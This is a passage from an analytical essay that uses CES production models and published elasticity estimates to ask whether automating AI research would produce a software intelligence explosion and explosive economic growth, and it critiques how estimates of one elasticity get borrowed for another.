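S = [α^(1/σ_T) × X^ρ_T + (1−α)^(1/σ_T) × L^ρ_T]^(1/ρ_T)

L is the human staff, X is AI labor measured in human researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. If there isn't enough AI labor to cover all of those tasks, S is L + X.

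The laboratory then combines research labor with experiment compute, E, to produce research, R:

R = [a × E^ρ_C + (1−a) × S^ρ_C]^(1/ρ_C)

Research raises software efficiency, A, at the growth rate δ × R^λ × A^(−β). Better software lets each chip do more work. Inside the laboratory this raises X, which closes the software loop. Outside, it raises M, the AI labor that customers use. M and human work, H, produce the economy's output:

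Y = [w × M^ρ_Y + (1−w) × H^ρ_Y]^(1/ρ_Y)

Each ρ equals 1 − 1/σ for its own σ, and w is the weight on AI. The formulas don't link the three exponents, so one can be high while the others are low.

### A hundredfold increase in research labor

With σ_T = 0.5, a laboratory whose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks can raise its research labor 100-fold if its AI labor is practically unlimited. If the AI can do every task, the same increase takes 99 AI workers for each human researcher.

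Suppose that each laboratory started with one unit of research labor and one unit of experiment compute, that the two have equal weights (a = 0.5), and that labor rises to 100 units while experiment compute stays fixed. The gain in research then depends on σ_C. At ρ_C = −0.4, the labor term is 100^(−0.4), or 0.158. Its average with the compute term, which is 1, is 0.579, and raising that to the power −2.5 shows that each laboratory does 3.9 times as much research. Under Cobb–Douglas (ρ_C = 0), the multiple is the square root of 100, or 10. At a σ_C of 2.58, the raw-compute estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, it is about 35.

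If both laboratories then get 100 times more AI labor, the one with 90 percent automation gains nothing, because its people can't get through their own tasks any faster. The fully automated laboratory's research rises from 3.9 to 5.3 times its original level at ρ_C = −0.4, from 10 to 100 times under Cobb–Douglas, and from 35 to about 3,200 times at σ_C = 2.58.

The next table gives research as a multiple of the starting amount when AI labor is unlimited and σ_T is 0.5.

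| Share of tasks AI can do | Research labor | Research, σ_C = 0.71 | Research, σ_C = 1 | Research, σ_C = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 100 | 3.9 | 10 | 35 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 5.3 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.7 | no limit | no limit |

With half the tasks automated, σ_C has little effect. Even if labor and compute were perfect substitutes, research would rise only 2.5-fold, because there is so little extra labor to substitute for compute. With σ_C at 0.71, automating the last 10 percent of tasks removes the limit on research labor but raises research only from 3.9 to 5.7. The dispute over σ_C is therefore entirely about laboratories that have automated nearly everything, which are in the lower right of the table.

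### From the laboratory to the economy

More research raises the growth rate of software, so its effect on the economy builds up over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. Suppose that software efficiency is initially growing at that pace, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and that research labor then jumps 100-fold and stays there. The calculation leaves out the extra research labor that better software would supply, to keep the steps separate.

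The table shows results after one year, with human workers and the chips that serve customers held constant. Output starts at 1, with AI and human work equally important.

| Laboratory | Research | Software efficiency after a year | Output, σ_Y = 0.5 | Output, σ_Y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra research labor | 1 | 2.5 | 1.43 | 1.7 |
| Extra labor, σ_C = 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 1.70 | 2.8 |
| Extra labor, σ_C = 1 | 10 | 12.5 | 1.85 | 5.2 |
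| Extra labor, σ_C = 2.58 | 35 | 49 | 1.96 | 16 |
| Unlimited software efficiency | – | no limit | 2 | no limit |

At σ_Y = 0.5, output can at most double, however much a laboratory improves its software. The laboratory with the highest σ_C ends the year with software nearly nine times as efficient as that of the laboratory with the lowest, but this difference makes the economy only 15 percent larger. At σ_Y = 2, the same difference makes the economy more than five times as large.

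The balanced start favors a large effect from AI, since software receives only about 2 percent of US income today. Even so, at σ_Y = 0.5 and the highest σ_C, explosive growth lasts only a year. Output nearly doubles in that time, and better software can then raise it by only another 2 percent.

The step from research to useful AI can also stall before σ_Y comes into play, because better algorithms may need larger training runs before they help. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. While A is below T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, they add nothing until training compute grows. The evidence that algorithmic progress has favored large models may have a more hopeful explanation. Developers were planning to scale up, so they had reason to look for algorithms that work at scale.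 With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different ones.

AI may also improve some parts of software more than others. Suppose a system depends on two processes whose compute requirements add up, so that 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. This is a CES function with an elasticity of 0.5 between the two parts. If the parts use the same amount of compute today and AI reduces one part's use to zero, the whole system becomes twice as efficient and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least where they are hard to check, such as designing new architectures. A laboratory could then see rapid progress on the easily checked parts and mistake it for the start of an explosion.

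### Which limit holds in the long run

The combined model has a fairly simple rule for a software intelligence explosion. Let research labor grow in proportion to A^m, and let the number of experiments that the fixed chips can run grow in proportion to A^n. If experiments cost as many chips as ever, n is 0. Research then grows in proportion to A raised to a power that depends on σ_C:

- the smaller of m and n if σ_C is below 1
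- the weighted average a × n + (1−a) × m if σ_C is exactly 1
- the larger of m and n if σ_C is above 1

An explosion requires λ times this power to exceed β. While people still do some of the research tasks, m is the smaller of the growth rates that Tadepalli derived for AI labor and for the human-bottleneck limit. Full automation removes the human limit, so m becomes the growth rate of AI labor. It doesn't change n, so the compute limit stays the same.

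For example, one laboratory in the task model improved fast in both capability and efficiency (η = 2 and μ = 1, with λ, β and σ_T all equal to 0.5). When its technology had risen 64-fold, its growth rate was 5.7 times the initial one. If the same laboratory also needs experiments, with a weight of 0.5 and a fixed supply, the multiple is 3.3 at σ_C = 2.58, 0.84 at σ_C = 1 and 0.28 at σ_C = 0.71. At σ_C = 1 the long-run growth rate is constant, because λ × (1−a) × m equals 0.5, the value of β. A laboratory that easily meets both of Tadepalli's conditions can therefore fail to accelerate because it needs experiments, which his model leaves out.

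A high σ_C doesn't prevent a slowdown in a laboratory whose progress is limited by its human tasks. In the same set of examples, the laboratory with rapid efficiency gains but slow capability gains had an m of 0.5. Since λ × m is 0.25, half of β, its progress slows down even if labor and experiment compute are very good substitutes. The one exception is a laboratory where the compute needed per experiment falls quickly (a large n). With σ_C above 1, running many more experiments could then make up for a shortage of thinking. Automated trial and error would drive research with little human judgment, which is easier to imagine for tuning a training recipe than for choosing what to build.

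None of these conditions contains σ_Y, and the condition for growth through accumulating capital does not contain σ_C either. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research might not bring explosive economic growth by itself. The next table shows the combinations, assuming that the laboratory's chips and the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do are fixed, but that the economy can still accumulate machines.

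| σ_C | σ_Y | Software intelligence explosion | Economic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Above 1 | Possible, if research labor grows fast enough | Can keep growing by accumulating machines, faster still if software explodes |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | Possible, if research labor grows fast enough | Rises to a ceiling |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | Only if experiments get cheaper fast enough | Can keep growing by accumulating machines |
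| Below 1 | Below 1 | Only if experiments get cheaper fast enough | Rises to a ceiling |

A software explosion could raise the ceilings in the last column by extending AI to more of the economy's tasks, if the capabilities it improves are useful outside AI research.

### Two elasticities that are related by derivation

Tadepalli derives that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human researchers equals σ_T when AI labor is plentiful and the share of tasks AI can do is fixed, so the nested model does not need a fourth elasticity. A laboratory that measured this elasticity over several years, as AI learned new tasks, would get a higher figure.

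No such derivation connects σ_T with σ_C, but both affect whether better AI makes human researchers more or less valuable to a laboratory. In the nested model, an extra unit of AI labor raises the value of one more human researcher only if σ_C is greater than σ_T times the share of compute in research. With σ_T = 0.5 and a compute share of one half, the threshold for σ_C is 0.25. Below it, AI and people still complement each other across tasks, but the laboratory can run too few experiments for either to do much more. Demand for human researchers could therefore fall as AI improves because chips are scarce, even if AI is no better than before at the work that only people do.

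### When output pays for more compute

So far we have assumed that the laboratory's stock of chips is fixed. If AI raises output, some of that output can be spent on more chips, including chips for experiments, which relaxes the limit that σ_C imposes. AI progress could accelerate as a result, but this would not be a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens with a fixed stock of compute.

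*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop together with the software loop. The model economy has several research sectors, and advances in one raise the productivity of research in others. Better software might help engineers design better chips, which would then speed up software research. Ideas get harder to find in every sector, but automation counteracts this through a technological feedback loop across the sectors and an economic feedback loop in which higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive when the combined loops outweigh the diminishing returns.

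Cunningham and colleagues apply this framework to AI companies. They list everything that accumulates, such as software efficiency, training data and the stocks of chips, and ask how much a 1 percent increase in each one speeds up additions to every other. The answers form a matrix. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the feedback loops together amplify an increase.

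With only two stocks, software and chips, the condition is simple enough to work through by hand. Assume that AI does all the research, that the laboratory and its customers draw on the same growing stock of chips in fixed proportions, that experiments get no cheaper, and that spending on chips rises in step with output. Let e be the output elasticity of AI in the economy, the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more AI labor. Progress then accelerates if

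(1−a) × r + e + a × r × e > 1.

Here a is compute's current share in research, and r = λ/β is the returns to research. The term (1−a) × r is the software loop, in which better AI does more research. The term e is a loop through chips alone, in which AI raises output, output buys chips, and the chips run more AI. The last term covers chips used in experiments, which lead to better software and then to more output.

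With r = 1.5 and a = 0.5, the software loop contributes 0.75, so it can't sustain acceleration by itself. The sum passes 1 if e is above about 0.14. Suppose instead that experiment compute is the bottleneck, so that a is close to 1 and extra research labor adds almost nothing. If the number of chips is fixed, an explosion is then impossible however high r is. If chips grow along with output, acceleration requires e above 0.4, which is demanding but possible.

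The value of e depends on σ_Y, because e equals AI's share of income in the CES function for the economy. If AI and human work start with equal shares, e is 0.5, which would be enough in both cases. But if σ_Y is 0.5, e falls to 0.14 when AI labor rises sixfold relative to human work, and to 0.09 when it rises tenfold. The loop then stops amplifying progress after a sixfold rise, or after only a 1.5-fold rise if experiments are a hard bottleneck. If σ_Y is 1, e stays constant, and if σ_Y is above 1, e rises as AI labor grows. So the most obvious way around a low σ_C works for long only if σ_Y is high enough, or if AI keeps taking over new tasks in the economy quickly enough to maintain its share of income.

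Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about automation, finding that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simple simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Such a small contribution from the other sectors can be enough because, in the two-stock condition, if the software loop already contributes 0.95, any e above 0.05 pushes the sum over 1. The result therefore depends heavily on how close the software loop comes to 1 by itself, which in turn depends on the disputed values of σ_C and r.

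A singularity here is a time at which the model's quantities become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects this to literally happen. The models describe growth before some limit takes over, much as exponential growth describes the early part of an S-shaped curve. One likely limit is how long the loop takes. A software improvement can reach a laboratory's AI workers within days or months, but extra output has to become revenue, then chip orders, and then working data centers with a power supply. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops through the wider economy to be slower for this reason. A laboratory might therefore be constrained by the σ_C limit for a year or more before new chips relieve it.

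The loop can be faster for a single company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Y can stand for one company's revenue or budget, and e for how much that budget rises when its AI improves. Then e could be much larger than AI's share of national income, because a company with better AI can attract customers and investors and buy a bigger share of existing chips without noticeably affecting total output. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investment still pays for most of their spending, so the loop currently depends mostly on what investors expect AI to earn. A company that expands this way takes chips its rivals could have used, so the world gets no more experiments until factories make more chips. A company with a tenth of the world's chips could at most increase its supply tenfold by outbidding others.

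Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress on its own once AI can do the research. It gives about 50 percent for software, about 65 percent for chip technology and about 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgments, but their order is plausible. In software and chip design, new ideas get harder to find, while a second chip factory is about as hard to build as the first. By these estimates, the loop most likely to sustain acceleration is also the one that depends most on factories and power plants. If σ_C is low, the pace of AI progress would depend largely on how fast these can be built.

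## Estimates of one elasticity used for another

Economists have published thousands of estimates of how easily capital and labor replace each other in ordinary production. For AI research, there is one attempt to estimate σ_C (between research labor and experiment compute) and none to estimate σ_T (between automated and human-only research tasks). Researchers who needed a value for AI research have often used an estimate of a different elasticity, so several figures in the debate were originally estimates of substitution between capital and labor in the US economy.

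### From factories to AI experiments

The best-known case is in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), which considers whether automated AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI would consider this about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But it expects research to need data from experiments as well, so the outcome depends on σ_C. Epoch AI writes that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter that we know about."

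*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in US manufacturing at about 0.7. Epoch AI uses this estimate as a comparison for σ_C, the elasticity in AI research. It says that if σ_C were also 0.7, an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. It adds that its evidence is too weak to rule out a σ_C of 1 or more, but it treats an explosion as unlikely by default.

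Epoch AI doesn't show how it got the tenfold figure, but the model of a fully automated laboratory with fixed chips can produce something similar. Suppose that labor and compute start out equally important and that better software doesn't make experiments cheaper. Progress accelerates only while r, the returns to research, times labor's output elasticity exceeds 1. That holds until software efficiency, relative to its starting level, reaches

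(r − 1)^(σ_C/(1−σ_C)).

With σ_C = 0.7 and r = 3, acceleration stops after a fivefold improvement, and it lasts beyond a tenfold improvement only if r exceeds 3.7. So Epoch AI's claim holds for most plausible values of r. But even with σ_C = 1, acceleration in this laboratory requires r above 2. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, so lowering σ_C to 0.7 makes a difference only if those estimates are too low.

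Epoch AI also cites evidence about σ_T. Software libraries and AI coding tools have automated much of the programming in research without a dramatic speedup, which suggests that research tasks complement one another. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is not direct evidence about substitution between labor and experiments. It is also weak evidence about σ_T, because even perfectly automating a fifth of research tasks would make research at most 1.6 times as fast at σ_T = 0.5 and 3.7 times as fast at σ_T = 0.83, and the tools were far from perfect.

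### What the factory data measured

Oberfield and Raval studied substitution between capital (buildings and equipment) and labor in factories, so their elasticity is a version of σ_Y for one sector. They first estimated how individual plants respond to wages, using a census that covers more than 180,000 plants a year. Wages differ between commuting zones, groups of US counties that share a labor market, while equipment costs roughly the same everywhere. If a plant's elasticity is 0.4, a 1 percent higher wage should lower the ratio of its capital costs to its wage bill by 0.6 percent. Most plant estimates were between 0.3 and 0.5.

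High wages might also reflect unusual local technology, which would distort the estimate. Oberfield and Raval therefore repeated the analysis using only wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate for which workers accept lower pay. The estimates stayed between 0.3 and 0.6.

The elasticity for manufacturing as a whole is higher because customers respond too. When wages rise, plants that use little labor gain a cost advantage and take business from the others. In the simplest version of the model, the overall elasticity is

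(1−χ) × σ + χ × ε.

Here σ is the elasticity within a plant, ε is the elasticity of demand for the plants' products, and χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. χ ranges from 0, when every plant uses the same mix of machines and people, to 1, when some plants use only machines and the rest only people. Measured values average about 0.1. With χ = 0.1, σ = 0.4 and ε = 3, the overall elasticity would be 0.66.

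In the journal version of the paper, Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for the manufacturing sector as a whole, with a slight decline between 1972 and 2007. Epoch AI's 0.7 is at the top of that range. At 0.5, if capital and labor start with equal shares, unlimited labor could at most double output. The newer estimates would therefore strengthen the case for a bottleneck, if they applied to AI research at all.

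### Davidson's reasons against the transfer

Tom Davidson replied to Epoch AI in April 2025, in the Forethought research note that derives the ceiling of about 6. He argues that σ_C is probably closer to 1 than the economic estimates suggest.

One of his objections is that most estimates cover short periods, such as how output changes in the next year, and that longer-run estimates tend to be higher. This objection doesn't apply well to Oberfield and Raval, because local wage differences are very persistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000, so plants have had years to adapt to them.

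Davidson has a stronger argument when he points out that firms also invent new production methods over time. He takes this idea from Charles Jones, who proposed it to explain why long-run growth fits Cobb–Douglas, which has an elasticity of 1. When Oberfield and Raval allow for such shifts in technology, the elasticity lies between their baseline and 1.

Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize AI research within days or weeks instead of decades. But new research methods need testing, and if the tests use experiment compute, the reorganization would be limited by the same compute shortage it is meant to relieve. Industrial history may also be a poor guide because firms mostly learned to replace scarce workers with abundant machines, whereas an AI laboratory would have to replace scarce machine time with abundant workers.

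Davidson gives an extreme example in which unlimited AI workers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. He doesn't consider it practical. It wouldn't help with a fixed stock of chips, because the workers' thinking also runs on chips and would take far more computation than the experiment itself.

His objection about range is more serious. Studies typically observe the ratio of labor to capital changing about twofold, while an explosion would change the ratio of labor to compute by many orders of magnitude. Doubling labor from a balanced start raises output 1.38-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 1.41-fold under Cobb–Douglas, so such studies could hardly detect a difference that becomes very large at extreme ratios. But this makes the estimates uncertain in both directions, because σ_C could also fall as labor becomes abundant. In the example of the accounting and bricklaying firms, an elasticity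 that started near 10 eventually fell below 1.

Davidson also notes that the economic data cover the effects of having more workers, but not of having smarter or faster ones. Oberfield and Raval do adjust for skill, by using wage bills instead of headcounts and by comparing local wages after accounting for education and experience. But this treats a skilled worker as equivalent to several less skilled ones, which is the assumption in dispute.

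The forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at an AI company became as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was that progress would be six times faster. At ρ_C = −0.4, extra labor alone could not achieve that from a balanced start, because it could make progress at most 5.7 times faster. At ρ_C = −0.2, a sixfold speedup would take about 100 times as much labor.

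If the guesses are roughly right, σ_C is higher than the factory figure, compute matters less today than assumed in the balanced start, or excellent researchers get more out of each experiment. Getting more out of each experiment would be like having more compute, and it is compatible with a low σ_C. We can't tell from eight guesses which of these explanations is right.

### The range from −0.2 to 0

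Davidson bases his preferred range for ρ_C mainly on his judgment of how much faster AI software would improve if unlimited, extremely capable AI researchers started work today with the same chips. He finds a maximum speedup below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With equal weights on labor and compute, those limits correspond to ρ_C values of −0.3 and −0.2.

He bases his judgment on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labor could do, such as inventing better algorithms, optimizing every part of the software, running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. He sees no close equivalent in a washing machine factory. This is a reasonable argument that manufacturing is a poor model for AI research, but the conversion to ρ_C depends on how scarce compute is now. The next table gives the lowest ρ_C consistent with each minimum speedup,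 with the matching σ_C in parentheses.

| Compute's current share in research | Speed can rise at least 10-fold | Speed can rise at least 30-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.52 (0.66) | −0.35 (0.74) |
| 0.5 | −0.30 (0.77) | −0.20 (0.83) |
| 0.7 | −0.15 (0.87) | −0.10 (0.91) |

If compute's share is 0.3, even a 10-fold minimum is compatible with the manufacturing estimate of 0.7 that Epoch AI uses, so someone could share Davidson's view of what AI researchers could achieve and still accept that estimate. Smaller experiments and early stopping let each chip run more experiments, which is a separate effect from a high σ_C. An analysis that raises ρ_C because of them and also includes the increase in experiments per chip counts the same improvement twice.

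Davidson's last argument is that AI could improve by several routes, and only one of them needs to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers might improve the software around a model, for example, or use AI systems to generate better training data. Oberfield and Raval's formula can be applied to this argument by replacing plants with research projects. Suppose the elasticity within each project is 0.4, and ε, which now measures how easily progress on one project replaces progress on another, is 3. The overall elasticity then exceeds 1 if χ is above about 0.23. The measured values of χ for manufacturing industries were all below 0.2, but AI projects may differ more in their need for compute than factories differ in their need for machines.

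The argument fails if the projects improve different parts of a system that all have to work. Then ε would itself be below 1, and progress on the projects that need few experiments couldn't make up for a lack of progress on the others. Researchers could also run out of ideas for such projects before making much progress.

The top of Davidson's range, ρ_C = 0, is the value used in his earlier report with Daniel Eth, and he now considers it a bit too high. Nearly all of the economic estimates he cites, which run from −1.2 to −0.15, lie below −0.2, so they contribute little to the range. He says the difference between −0.2 and 0 becomes important only late in an explosion. The difference is small for a tenfold rise in labor, but a thousandfold rise already speeds up research 10-fold at −0.2 and 32-fold at 0.

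### Where the task elasticity of 0.61 comes from

Tadepalli takes his central value for σ_T, 0.61, from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the world economy. In that model, 0.61 is the elasticity of substitution between all the tasks that workers do, from nursing to bookkeeping. Epoch AI sets ρ to −0.65 by default, which gives a σ of 0.61, and allows values from −5 to −0.2, which give a σ between 0.17 and 0.83.

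The default value comes from estimates of substitution between capital and labor. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) analyzes 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. Epoch AI took its long-run range of 0.45 to 0.87, converted both ends to ρ and averaged them. The average is actually about −0.69, which would make σ 0.59. Averaging the two elasticities directly would have given 0.66.

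Epoch AI then widened the range by judgment and kept its upper end below zero so that tasks would always be gross complements. The 0.83 that Tadepalli uses as his upper limit for AI research is therefore a modeling choice, not the highest measured value.

The first of the two steps in this chain uses substitution between capital and labor to represent substitution between the economy's tasks. Economic theory partly justifies this, but 0.61 is probably too high for tasks, because long-run estimates also reflect the reassignment of tasks to machines. *GATE* also combines ordinary capital with labor in a Cobb–Douglas function, which has an elasticity of 1. It therefore applies estimates of capital–labor substitution to a different pair of inputs and uses a higher elasticity for capital and labor themselves.

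The second step assumes that tasks in a laboratory substitute for each other as easily as tasks in the whole economy do, and no theory supports that assumption. Extra coding might make up for a shortage of good research ideas either more easily or less easily than extra bookkeeping makes up for a shortage of nurses.

Tadepalli cites two other models with similar values. Davidson's 2023 report on how fast AI could advance uses 0.67, and a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh uses 0.5. According to Tadepalli, both also draw on aggregate estimates of capital–labor substitution. The similarity of 0.5, 0.61 and 0.67 therefore doesn't mean that three independent studies agree about research.

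Tadepalli sets the bottom of his range for σ_T at 0 because Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ_C for near-frontier experiments was close to 0. He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect, because compute runs experiments in their work and AI workers in his. He leaves out their raw-compute estimate of 2.58 because his model requires σ_T to be below 1. He notes that the capability condition holds automatically above 1. The bottom of his range therefore comes from an estimate for research labor and experiments, and the top from one for capital and labor in the economy.

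Using a borrowed estimate of σ_T does little harm to Tadepalli's main result. In his simulations, learning σ_T exactly would remove only about 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 45 percent for the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run. The value of σ_T matters more if automation is slow. With his lowest estimate of how much work AI takes over as it learns to handle longer tasks, and his other inputs unchanged, the capability condition holds only if σ_T is above about 0.46. σ_T also matters greatly for the size of a speedup, because the human-bottleneck limit varies widely over his range for it.

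### Mistaking σ for ρ

The range of 0.45 to 0.87 also appeared in 2025 in online discussions of a software intelligence explosion. These discussions often used ρ, which, like σ, can take values between 0 and 1, so readers could easily mistake the range for values of ρ. One participant clarified that it refers to σ and that the equivalent range for ρ is −1.22 to −0.15.

The mistake would reverse the conclusion. The table shows what happens to research when labor rises and compute stays fixed, from a balanced start.

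| Number | Read as | Value of the other parameter | Research with 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | σ (correct) | ρ = −1.22 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.45 | ρ | σ = 1.8 | 28 | none |
| 0.87 | σ (correct) | ρ = −0.15 | 6.8 | 103 |
| 0.87 | ρ | σ = 7.7 | 46 | none |

A negative number is normally a ρ, because σ can't be negative in theory, and a number above 1 must be a σ. But an estimated σ can be negative. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ_C is −0.10, and someone who took it for a ρ would get a σ_C of 0.91 and a ceiling of 1,024.

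The participant corrected the notation, but the range still didn't measure anything about AI research. Others then proposed −1.22 to −0.15 as a starting estimate of ρ for software, although both ends of that range describe capital and labor in the US economy.

### When a borrowed number is useful

An estimate of one elasticity can serve as a first guess at another if whoever uses it gives a reason to expect the two to be similar. Epoch AI's reason is that inputs complement each other in many parts of the economy, so they may do so in AI research. This supports guessing that σ_C is below 1, but it doesn't support 0.7 specifically or the ceiling that follows from it. Evidence from other sciences in which researchers share expensive equipment would be more relevant, because those researchers also have to choose which experiments to run.

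Estimates for capital and labor also vary too much to give a precise number. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two methodological problems. If applied to AI research from a balanced start, 0.9 would cap the speedup at 512-fold and 0.3 at only 1.3-fold. Oberfield and Raval also list estimates of 1.25 and above, which would imply no cap.

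A first guess should therefore count for little once direct evidence exists. Suppose someone starts with a σ_C of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and takes Whitfill and Wu's standard errors at face value. Combining this guess with their raw-compute estimate gives about 2.0, and with their near-frontier estimate about 0, so the answer depends almost entirely on which kind of experiment AI research needs. With a standard deviation of only 0.1, the combined values would be 0.85 and 0.51. Both are below 1, so the factory data behind the guess would have decided whether a ceiling exists.

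## Arguments about explosive progress that answer a different question

People can confuse the three elasticities even when they don't use an estimate of one as the value of another. One person makes a claim about AI research, another replies with a fact about the economy, and the reply sounds relevant because both talk about explosions and bottlenecks. To judge such a reply, it helps to ask which elasticity the claim depends on and whether the reply gives any evidence about it.

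### An ordinary-looking economy

In July 2026, after an AI system had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics, the economics blogger Noah Smith remarked on how little else had changed. Long-distance trucking, for example, employed slightly more people than a decade earlier. His Noahpinion post *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* quotes Clifford Sosin, who wrote that superintelligence had arrived but turned out to be incremental, with "No takeoff. No explosion." In Sosin's account, people had expected machines to advance beyond where humans could follow, but got a tool that writes excellent code, beats people at many tasks and will reshape the economy.

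Sosin finds the best AI systems smarter than his friends but not beyond comprehension, which is relevant to how far AI has progressed. His other observation, that most people hardly noticed, is evidence about a software explosion only if such an explosion would quickly change ordinary life. It would if σ_Y, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor in the economy, were high. At the value of 0.5 that Jones and Tonetti use, even infinitely productive software would add only about 2 percent to output. Someone who believes in weak links should therefore expect an ordinary-looking economy whether or not AI research is accelerating.

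Smith himself distinguishes the two, since he thinks the intelligence explosion has already begun but daily life is much the same. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from November 2026, he gives a reason for the economy to lag. A technology often adds little to output until it becomes worth adopting, and then adds a lot quickly, as studies of electrification and computerized machines have found. If AI follows this pattern, output statistics from before that point are weak evidence of how capable AI is or how fast output will grow afterward.

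### Fast progress in the laboratory

The opposite inference goes from AI research to the economy. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defines the Singularity as economic growth so rapid that standard economic intuitions begin to break down. He describes a path to it in which AI systems write code, run experiments and optimize chips, and later do AI research, with each generation helping to build the next more quickly. He adds that the bottlenecks are real, so he isn't predicting growth from research alone. But every step on that path could happen while σ_Y stayed low, in which case AI research would speed up without the growth in his definition.

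Moll and Imas address the right elasticity when they reply to forecasts of double-digit growth. They accept that AI capabilities are exploding and argue about what people will buy and how quickly businesses will automate. They point out that Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. They suggest that people in the industry may extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. That is an easy mistake to make in a software company, where AI already does much of the work.

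Even automating all research and development, not just AI research, might raise output less than expected. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* puts the output elasticity of labor in the US economy at about 0.6, probably around five times that of R&D. On those figures, doubling all labor raises output by about 52 percent, and doubling R&D by about 9 percent. A large gain in research therefore doesn't automatically produce a large gain in output, though these elasticities describe small changes from today's economy and don't establish what a thousandfold increase in research would do.

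In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan took recursive self-improvement seriously but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could also explode while economic growth stays modest for a reason unrelated to σ_Y. Better algorithms may improve both the narrow capabilities that help AI research and the broad ones that raise economic output, but in Cunningham and colleagues' model only the narrow ones feed back into research. The condition for accelerating algorithms therefore doesn't include the broad capabilities.

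Broad capabilities accelerate only if they keep benefiting from better algorithms. Let p be the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 percent. Broad capabilities grow at p times the growth rate of A. If each 1 percent rise in A raises the growth rate of A by x percent and changes p by q percent, the growth rate of broad capabilities changes by x + q percent. When q is negative enough to outweigh x, the growth of broad capabilities slows even as algorithms improve faster. Cunningham and colleagues call q a superelasticity.

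For example, let x be 0.3 and q be −0.5, and let p start at 1. Once algorithms are 100 times as efficient, they improve four times as fast as they did at the start. But p has fallen to 0.1, so broad capabilities improve only 40 percent as fast as they did. Broad capabilities can rise by a factor of about 7.4 at most, however efficient the algorithms become. Even a σ_Y above 1 would then add little to growth, because customers would have little additional AI labor to use.

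Cunningham and colleagues think a fall in p is plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems. Ordinary scaling might be enough to make AI superhuman at improving algorithms, while other practical skills might need data that developers lack. But they guess that q is close to zero for AI capabilities as a whole, since an index of capabilities has risen steadily with each multiplication of training compute. That index summarizes benchmark scores, and benchmarks favor tasks with checkable answers, so it is weaker evidence about the messy work that makes up much of the economy.

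The division is also a simplification. Progress might accelerate on every task whose results are easy to verify, including much of mathematics and coding, which would affect the real economy very unevenly. Progress on narrow tasks could also lead to broader gains. For example, an AI system optimizing for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning during use, which would help with almost any kind of work. Unless that happens, a researcher who sees algorithms improving ever faster and an economist who forecasts 4 percent growth could both be right.

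### After AI can do every research task

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument with numbers in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a leading laboratory would go from a few hundred researchers and engineers to more than 100,000 times as many automated ones. These could make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude at the current pace, within a year.

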